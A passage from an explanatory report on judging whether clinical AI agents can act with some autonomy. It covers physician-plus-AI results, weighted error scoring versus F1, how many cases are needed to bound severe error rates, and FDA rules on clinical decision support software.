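The physicians did better when they had access to AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, so the physicians' plans and the model's suggestions evidently each included useful actions that the other lacked. The physicians sent the model only 1.8 messages per case on average, so many may have treated it as a quick reference.

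A second model can also review the first one's advice. In the same study, review by a different model scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review, but it beat the best single model only when the final reviewer was strong. For selective autonomy, disagreement between two different models could be a useful reason to hand over, since they are less likely to make the same mistake than two runs of one model.

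### Why F1 hides the worst errors

Suppose a patient with a blood clot in the lung needs ten actions. One is an anticoagulant, which physicians rate as critical, and the other nine are routine tests whose omission would do only mild harm. Agent A leaves out one routine test and agent B leaves out the anticoagulant. Neither recommends anything inappropriate. Both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, so both get an F1 of 0.95.

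NOHARM instead gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. The ten actions then have a total weight of 24 + 9 = 33. Agent A's recall is 32/33, or 0.97, and agent B's is 9/33, or 0.27. With a precision of 1, F1 is 0.98 for agent A and 0.43 for agent B.

The weights count a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one, which is somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose them because they kept the ranking of the models stable, not because anyone had judged that ratio to be right. An agent can also offset a severe error in its score by getting many small things right. For a decision about autonomy, the share of cases with a severe error is easier to interpret than any F1 score.

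### How many cases it would take

Even an agent that makes no severe error in a test may have a considerable error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no severe error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

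*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Cases without a severe error | Error rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent could therefore handle all 100 original NOHARM cases perfectly and still make a severe error in 3% of patients. To show that its rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need to complete about 3,000 cases without a severe error, or about 4,700 if it made one.

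A hospital might want to limit an agent to tasks it does well. In CliniCARE-Bench, average accuracy ranged from 37% for a pneumonia severity score to 92% for whether care near the end of life matched the patient's goals. But each scenario had only 30 cases, so an agent that got them all right could still have a true error rate of up to 10%.

In practice, the number would usually have to be higher. Only cases the agent decides itself count, so at an answer rate of 60% it would need 5,000 cases to collect 3,000 decisions. Reviewers may also miss errors. If they catch only half, which is plausible for omissions, the bound doubles to 6 / *n*, and the agent needs 6,000 decisions.

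Variants of the same case add much less information than new patients. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but they come from 100 cases, and results within a case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). The usual correction for clustering makes the 1,100 tasks equivalent to only about 120 to 180 independent ones, so an agent that made no errors on them could still have a true error rate as high as about 2 to 3%. This bound applies only to similar patients and to the version of the agent that the hospital tested. The result is weaker evidence once the model or summarisation prompt changes.

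### Software whose reasoning a clinician cannot review

In the United States, decision-support software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four legal criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its current, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The fourth requires that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The agency's presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) advises developers to describe the software's data and validation in plain language and to show the relevant patient information in the output, including what is unknown. The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because people under time pressure rely more on automated advice and may fail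 to act if the software does not prompt them. It treats an alert for sepsis or stroke as a device, but Covington, a law firm, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not defined when a decision is time-critical. Software that fails the fourth criterion is not banned, but it remains a device under FDA oversight. An agent that places orders without a clinician's approval would almost certainly fail this criterion, since nobody reviews its reasoning before it acts.
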